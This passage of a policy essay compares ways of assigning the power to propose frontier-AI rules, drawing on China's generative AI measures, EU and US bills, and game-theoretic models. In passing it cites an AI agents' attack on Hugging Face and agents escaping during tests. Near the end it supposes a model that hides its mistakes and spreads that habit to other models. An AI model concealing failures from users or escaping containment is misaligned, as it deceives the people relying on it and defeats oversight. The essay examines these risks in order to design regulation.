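The public consultation may not explain all these changes, because two other things happened between April and July. First, the CAC had published the draft alone, but it issued the final text jointly with ministries that promote industry, science and economic development. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, list the CAC's less prominent role among the notable changes. When a subject falls under several ministries, Chinese law requires them to act together or go to the State Council (the central government). The CAC, which regulates content, therefore had to agree on the final text with officials concerned about economic growth.

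Second, the leadership was becoming friendlier to technology companies. On 12 July, the day before the measures came out, the newsletter Pekingnology reported that Premier Li Qiang had publicly shown support for the big platforms. All three influences pushed in the same direction, but the comments that companies sent to the CAC are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

For the same reason, the Chinese case is a poor test of capture. The text clearly became more favorable to industry, but whether that harmed the public interest depends on the provision. Dropping the ban on profiling removed a protection for users, while dropping the identity check meant they had to hand over less data. Existing laws on cybersecurity and personal data already covered parts of both subjects, so the final text may also fit better with the rest of Chinese law. The bigger difficulty is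 that Chinese legislators, courts and newspapers can seldom challenge a regulator openly, so few people could show that the CAC was captured or simply wrong.

The measures, in which one regulator acted quickly on the risks that mattered most to it, are also narrow. They deal mainly with what a service tells the public and how its provider handles data. They do not directly address the catastrophic risks covered by the FRONTIER bill and, like the AI Act, may not cover an agent that escapes during a company's own tests.

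### The general AI law that China put off

In 2023 observers expected the measures to be a step toward a general AI law. The State Council listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but its 2025 plan contained only a general commitment to legislate for the healthy development of AI. The legislature did add an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, and that amendment took effect on 1 January 2026. China does not appear to have adopted a general AI law by early December 2026.

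The State Council and groups of legislators can submit bills, so the CAC is not formally blocking a broad AI law. In practice, the Communist Party's leadership decides which bills go ahead, and it may have feared that a broad law would slow Chinese companies in their competition with American ones. There was probably also less pressure for a law because ministries can issue binding rules in four months. Without one, companies must follow separate rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI and the labeling of AI content, each written to address a particular concern at the time.

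## Five ways to assign the power to propose frontier-AI rules

A Chinese regulator issues its own AI rules, the European Commission proposes laws that others amend, and South Korean legislators can introduce bills alongside their government. A country that wants rules for frontier AI could copy one of these arrangements or combine them. The table defines five designs, where "the regulator" means an expert public agency for frontier AI and "the legislature" means the elected body that passes laws.

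| Design | Who may put forward a text | What the legislature may do | If the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed monopoly | The regulator only | Accept or reject | No new rule |
| Open monopoly | The regulator only | Amend, then accept or reject | No new rule |
| Shared initiative | The regulator and any legislator | Amend, then accept or reject | A legislator can propose one |
| First turn | The regulator until a deadline, then legislators too | Amend, then accept or reject | Legislators can propose one after the deadline |
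| Delegated rulemaking | The regulator writes and adopts detailed rules under a statute | Change the statute, and perhaps veto a rule | Others can petition, sue or change the statute |

Oregon's school boards had a closed monopoly, and the Commission has an open one over most EU law. Congress could not easily give a regulator either kind, because each chamber sets its own procedure and can change it by majority vote. The nearest American precedent is "fast track" for trade agreements. Congress voted yes or no, without amendments, on bills to carry out agreements the president had negotiated, but members could still introduce other trade bills.

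The period for a first turn starts on a date set in the statute or after a specified trigger, such as a serious incident. The Commission's power to issue common specifications when AI standards are missing is a similar fallback, but the standards bodies can postpone its use by plausibly promising to deliver the standards. A first turn should therefore end automatically.

The trigger also needs a clear definition. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Congress passed a cyber incident reporting law in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of the incidents companies must report. A reluctant regulator could spend as long arguing about whether its time limit had started to run.

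Under delegated rulemaking, outsiders can challenge the regulator by petition, lawsuit or legislative veto, but in the United States these routes are slow or weak. Anyone may petition an agency for a rule and can usually go to court if it refuses. Environmental groups and others petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency in 1999 to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency refused in 2003, the Supreme Court ruled against it in 2007 in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, and the first standards came in 2010. The legislative veto is limited because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one chamber of Congress cannot cancel an agency's decision on its own. Both chambers must pass a resolution, which the president may veto. In the EU, either Parliament or the Council can stop a delegated act.

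### Scarce expertise

Few people can test whether a frontier model would help someone build a weapon or deceive its own operators, and AI companies pay them well. If a regulator, several committees and 50 states each hire a few of them, each may have too few to write a sound rule. Supporters of a monopoly on proposals conclude that one office should employ these experts and draft the rules.

The regulator may not have enough experts either. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI systems still rest on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong forum post, criticizes the July FRONTIER bill on similar grounds. The bill gives most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, but none of the nine sections in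 the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office is about that official's staff or budget.

Supporters can reply that Congress should then strengthen the office, because only a public body can force companies to open their records. That is a good reason to give the office money and legal access to those records, but it doesn't show that the office needs a monopoly on proposals, since it could share what it learns with legislators who write their own bills.

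*Collective Decisionmaking and Standing Committees* (Gilligan and Krehbiel, 1987) explains why an expert might need protection from amendments. Its example is the US House, which often limits its own right to amend a committee's bill. Studying a subject takes effort, and a committee gains less from studying if it expects the House to rewrite its bill. If the House restricts amendments, the committee can use what it learns to get a result closer to its own ideal, so it has more reason to study.

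An example based loosely on their model shows how this could work for AI. Suppose a hazard is equally likely to be mild or severe, and no rule exists. On the 0-to-10 scale of strictness, the median legislator wants 1 for a mild hazard and 5 for a severe one. The regulator wants one point more in each case. It can find out whether the hazard is mild or severe, but it dislikes the effort as much as it would dislike a rule 1.5 points away from its ideal.

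| | Rule if mild | Rule if severe | Legislator's average distance from ideal | Regulator's average distance from ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No study, open rule | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Study, open rule | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Study, closed rule | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

Without a study, the regulator would end up two points from its ideal on average under either rule. Under an open rule, a study would cut that distance by one point. The regulator needs a gain of at least 1.5 to justify a study, so it does none and the legislature has to guess. Under a closed rule, a study would cut the distance to zero, so the regulator does one. Giving up the right to amend therefore leaves the median legislator better off, one point from her ideal instead of two.

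This works only if the regulator and the legislature want similar things. A regulator that wanted four points more than the legislature would propose 2, the most the legislature would accept, for a mild hazard and 9 for a severe one. Even if the regulator did the study, the median legislator would be 2.5 points from her ideal on average, which is worse than if the legislature had guessed 3. Gilligan and Krehbiel likewise find that restricting amendments is worthwhile only when the committee's preferences are not too far from the chamber's.

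Their argument supports a closed monopoly much more than an open one. If legislators can amend the text, or use the regulator's findings to propose a rival, the regulator loses much of its reward. The Commission is a partial exception, because the Council must be unanimous to amend a proposal without the Commission's agreement.

A legislature can also get information without giving up its power to amend. It can pay for studies, order the regulator to publish them, or consult more than one expert. *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) shows that a legislature can in principle learn everything it needs under an open rule if it hears from two informed committees that lean in opposite directions. For frontier AI, these could be a safety regulator and an agency that promotes the industry, provided both understand the models well.

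### Consistency and speed

A single drafting office can use the same definition of a frontier model in every text and check each new duty against the old ones. South Korea had no such office, but a committee merged 19 bills into one law. Defenders of a monopoly on proposing rules could respond by citing Colorado's special session, which deadlocked.

Both places needed someone to combine the bills before the vote, but only one managed it. Whoever does this doesn't have to control who submits bills. A legislature could, for example, require the regulator to publish an opinion on every AI bill within 30 days, listing the bill's conflicts with existing law.

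The summer of 2026 offers some evidence that legislators can respond quickly to a surprise, contrary to the argument that a standing office could act while they were still learning the subject. On 23 July, soon after the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, House members unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A month later, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was seeking to add language on containing AI systems to the FRONTIER Act and wanted a markup in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). *Congress moves at tech pace* lists him among the bill's original cosponsors.

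Legislators therefore had texts within weeks, but their leaders did not schedule votes on them. A regulator with a monopoly on proposing statutes would have needed the same votes. It might have written a better bill, and a closed rule would have saved time on amendments. In an emergency, though, the largest gain in speed comes from letting an official act before any vote, which delegated rulemaking allows without such a monopoly.

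### One office to persuade

An industry that wants no rule can block one more easily if only one office has the power to propose it. Suppose the industry has a 30 percent chance of persuading each office not to propose a rule. If two offices decide independently and either may propose, the chance that neither does is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent. But if a proposal needs the consent of both, the industry has to persuade only one, and its chance of success rises to 51 percent. Adding an office therefore protects the public from this kind of lobbying only if the new office can act alone.

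Two offices may not be independent in practice, because the same president may appoint both heads and the same companies may lobby both. Large companies can also follow several offices at once, while a small consumer group may manage only one. With more proposers, companies have more people to approach with their own drafts, as Anthropic did in Congress.

Some of these problems have remedies, such as separate appointments and budgets. Having too few proposers is also riskier than having too many. A company that persuades a sole proposer to do nothing keeps any rule from being proposed. If it instead finds a friendly legislator to introduce a weak bill, the bill still needs a majority, and other legislators can strengthen it under an open rule.

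*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) gives another reason to divide regulators. In its model, a regulator can learn things about a firm that the public cannot see, and may hide them in return for a favor. A single regulator that knows everything also knows how much its silence is worth to the firm. If two regulators each learn only part of this information, neither knows what the other has found, so each is less able to make a corrupt deal, and preventing such deals costs the public less.

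With frontier AI, one agency could test models for dangerous capabilities while another inspected companies' security and training records. An official who found a dangerous capability would not know whether the other agency had logs showing the company already knew about it. Hiding the test result would therefore be riskier for the official and less valuable to the company.

With this division, the agencies might miss hazards that are visible only when somebody compares the tests with the logs. The two agencies would also compete for the same few experts. They could exchange information after each has filed a report, which would preserve some of the protection unless they colluded. Laffont and Martimort's argument is about who gathers information on a firm, so it supports separate evaluators more directly than it supports several bodies with the right to propose laws.

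A single office can also miss a hazard even when no one lobbies it, as the Commission did with general-purpose models in 2021. But other proposers can miss the same hazard, as Parliament did when it asked for an AI law in 2020. Additional proposers help most when they hear from different people, such as security agencies, unions or victims of accidents.

### Where the American bills fit

All three December bills combine delegated rulemaking with shared initiative. A regulator in the Commerce Department would write or apply detailed rules, and any member of Congress could still introduce a bill to change the statute. The bills differ in what the regulator may decide and in what happens if it does nothing.

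The July text of the FRONTIER bill required the Under Secretary to review the minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks at least once a year. Outside verifiers for the very largest developers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary could demand an extra assessment at any time.

The July text did not let the Under Secretary redefine catastrophic risk or set a general safety level that models must reach before release. Hashim and colleagues write that Trahan's November revision also lacks binding federal safety standards. It still relies on outside verifiers and lets the government block dangerous models.

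Under the July text, verifiers could start the process, but only the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model. If new evidence undermined an earlier favorable finding, a verifier had to report this within seven days. If it found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it had 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. The Secretary had to consult the Under Secretary but did not need the Under Secretary's agreement.

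The Secretary would be the only federal official who could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, according to the summary from Trahan's office. That would make the Secretary an obvious target for lobbying. A suspended developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The summary mentions no similar hearing for a verifier whose warning the Secretary had ignored. Congress would receive every order and a twice-yearly report on the use of the power, but it might not learn of referrals that led to no order.

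Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, so a developer would have to wait if the regulator did nothing. This would give the developer a reason to supply evidence and press for a decision. Under FRONTIER, by contrast, a developer that had met its reporting duties could release its model unless somebody stopped it. Outside verifiers would assess models under both bills.

A deadline for approvals could undo this advantage. The Institute for Security and Technology makes a related criticism of another proposed federal framework, which requires models to be evaluated before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body in the Commerce Department. CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. How well the requirement worked would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing. If approvals under MONITOR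 became automatic after a set time, a company could also benefit from an understaffed regulator.

The SAFE AI Act draft gives the regulator the widest powers. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow and to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

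SAFE would also let people outside the government act, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If an escaped agent damaged a company's systems, the company could sue without waiting for a regulator. In her office's release, Rep. Sara Jacobs also promises civil penalties and emergency powers for "a serious and immediate danger". The emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures only after 18 months.

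No American bill creates a true first turn, but the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, has one feature of it, which is that Congress would get an expert's plan by a fixed date. According to *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* by MIRI, a research institute that warns about superintelligent AI, the Department of Energy would test advanced AI systems and send Congress a detailed recommendation for federal oversight within 360 days. The bill's text on congress.wiki requires the plan to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results. Legislators could propose their own bills without waiting for the plan, so the department could not hold anything up by missing the deadline.

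### A new hazard under each design

Suppose evaluators discover that a popular AI model hides its mistakes and passes this tendency on to other companies' models through the text it writes. Those models start hiding failed backups and wrong invoices from their users. Each loss is small, but there are thousands of them, and no existing rule covers the problem. It would also fall outside the July FRONTIER definition of catastrophic risk, because no single incident comes near 50 victims or $1 billion in damage.

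Assume that the clock starts on the day the evaluators publish their findings, and that:

- a legislator needs 30 days to draft a bill, and the regulator needs 60
- the legislature needs 60 days for a yes-or-no vote, or 180 days if it can amend the text
- a first turn lasts 90 days
- rulemaking takes 180 days

The table shows the earliest day a rule could be adopted, and "never" means the rule can't be adopted until the person blocking it relents. These times are optimistic, since the EU took just over seven months to amend and adopt its AI omnibus under a hard deadline.

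| Design | Nobody blocks | The regulator refuses to act | Legislative leaders refuse to hold a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed monopoly | Day 120 | Never | Never |
| Open monopoly | Day 240 | Never | Never |
| Shared initiative | Day 210 | Day 210 | Never |
| First turn | Day 240 | Day 270 | Never |
| Delegated rulemaking, if the statute covers the hazard | Day 180 | Day 210, by a new law | Day 180 |
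| Delegated rulemaking, if it does not | Day 210, by a new law | Day 210, by a new law | Never |

With a closed monopoly, the regulator presents its text on day 60 and the legislature votes on day 120. This is the fastest design if everyone cooperates, but the resulting rule may be far from what most legislators want. As in the earlier example, a regulator that wants a strictness of 9 gets it even if the median legislator wants 5. A regulator that wants no rule can decline to propose one, and legislators can do little except complain or replace the regulator's head.

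Legislators with amendment rights would change the same text to a 5 by day 240. Under an open monopoly, the danger is again that a regulator that wants a 2 will therefore propose nothing. The evaluators' findings then lead only to requests, which the regulator can refuse.

Under shared initiative, any legislator can publish a bill on day 30. The regulator can criticize it or offer a better text on day 60, but cannot stop it. Legislative leaders can still block the bill by not scheduling a vote, unless a majority forces one through a procedure such as a discharge petition.

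With the first turn, the regulator has until day 90 to make a proposal. Legislators can have their own bill ready by then and introduce it on day 91, so a silent regulator delays the law by only 30 days compared with a cooperative one. The regulator that wants a strictness of 2 also has less reason to stay silent, because silence no longer keeps the strictness at 0 and a proposal at least lets it influence the details.

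It might instead submit an almost empty text on day 89 to keep its turn. This tactic would fail if legislators could amend the text freely, because they could add the duties they want, much as Parliament and the Council added general-purpose models to the AI Act. The tactic would work under a closed rule, which bars amendments, because legislators would have to choose between an almost empty law and none.

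Under delegated rulemaking, the result depends on how broadly the legislature wrote the original statute. If the statute lets the regulator deal with any serious deception by AI models, the regulator can adopt a rule by day 180 without a legislative vote. Companies can challenge the rule in court, and legislators can try to overturn it. If the regulator refuses to act, a petition could take years, so legislators would do better to pass a new law, which they could do by day 210.

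Under a narrow statute like the July FRONTIER text, the regulator would lack the power to make this rule. The regulator could argue that thousands of linked losses are a "single incident", but since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), American judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Congress could write the new duty into the statute by day 210. If Congress only widened the definition and left the details to the regulator, the rule would arrive around day 390.

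For a more dangerous hazard, an emergency order could apply until a rule or law was ready. Suppose the model's behavior spread to systems that control power plants, and a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the July FRONTIER text, the referral would reach the Secretary by day 3. A provisional order of 45 days followed by a final one of 90 would last until about day 138, and one renewal would extend it to about day 228. That is long enough to write a rule or, if these optimistic timelines hold, to pass a law. But the Secretary would have to act on the referral, make a new finding for the renewal, and be ready to defend the order in court.
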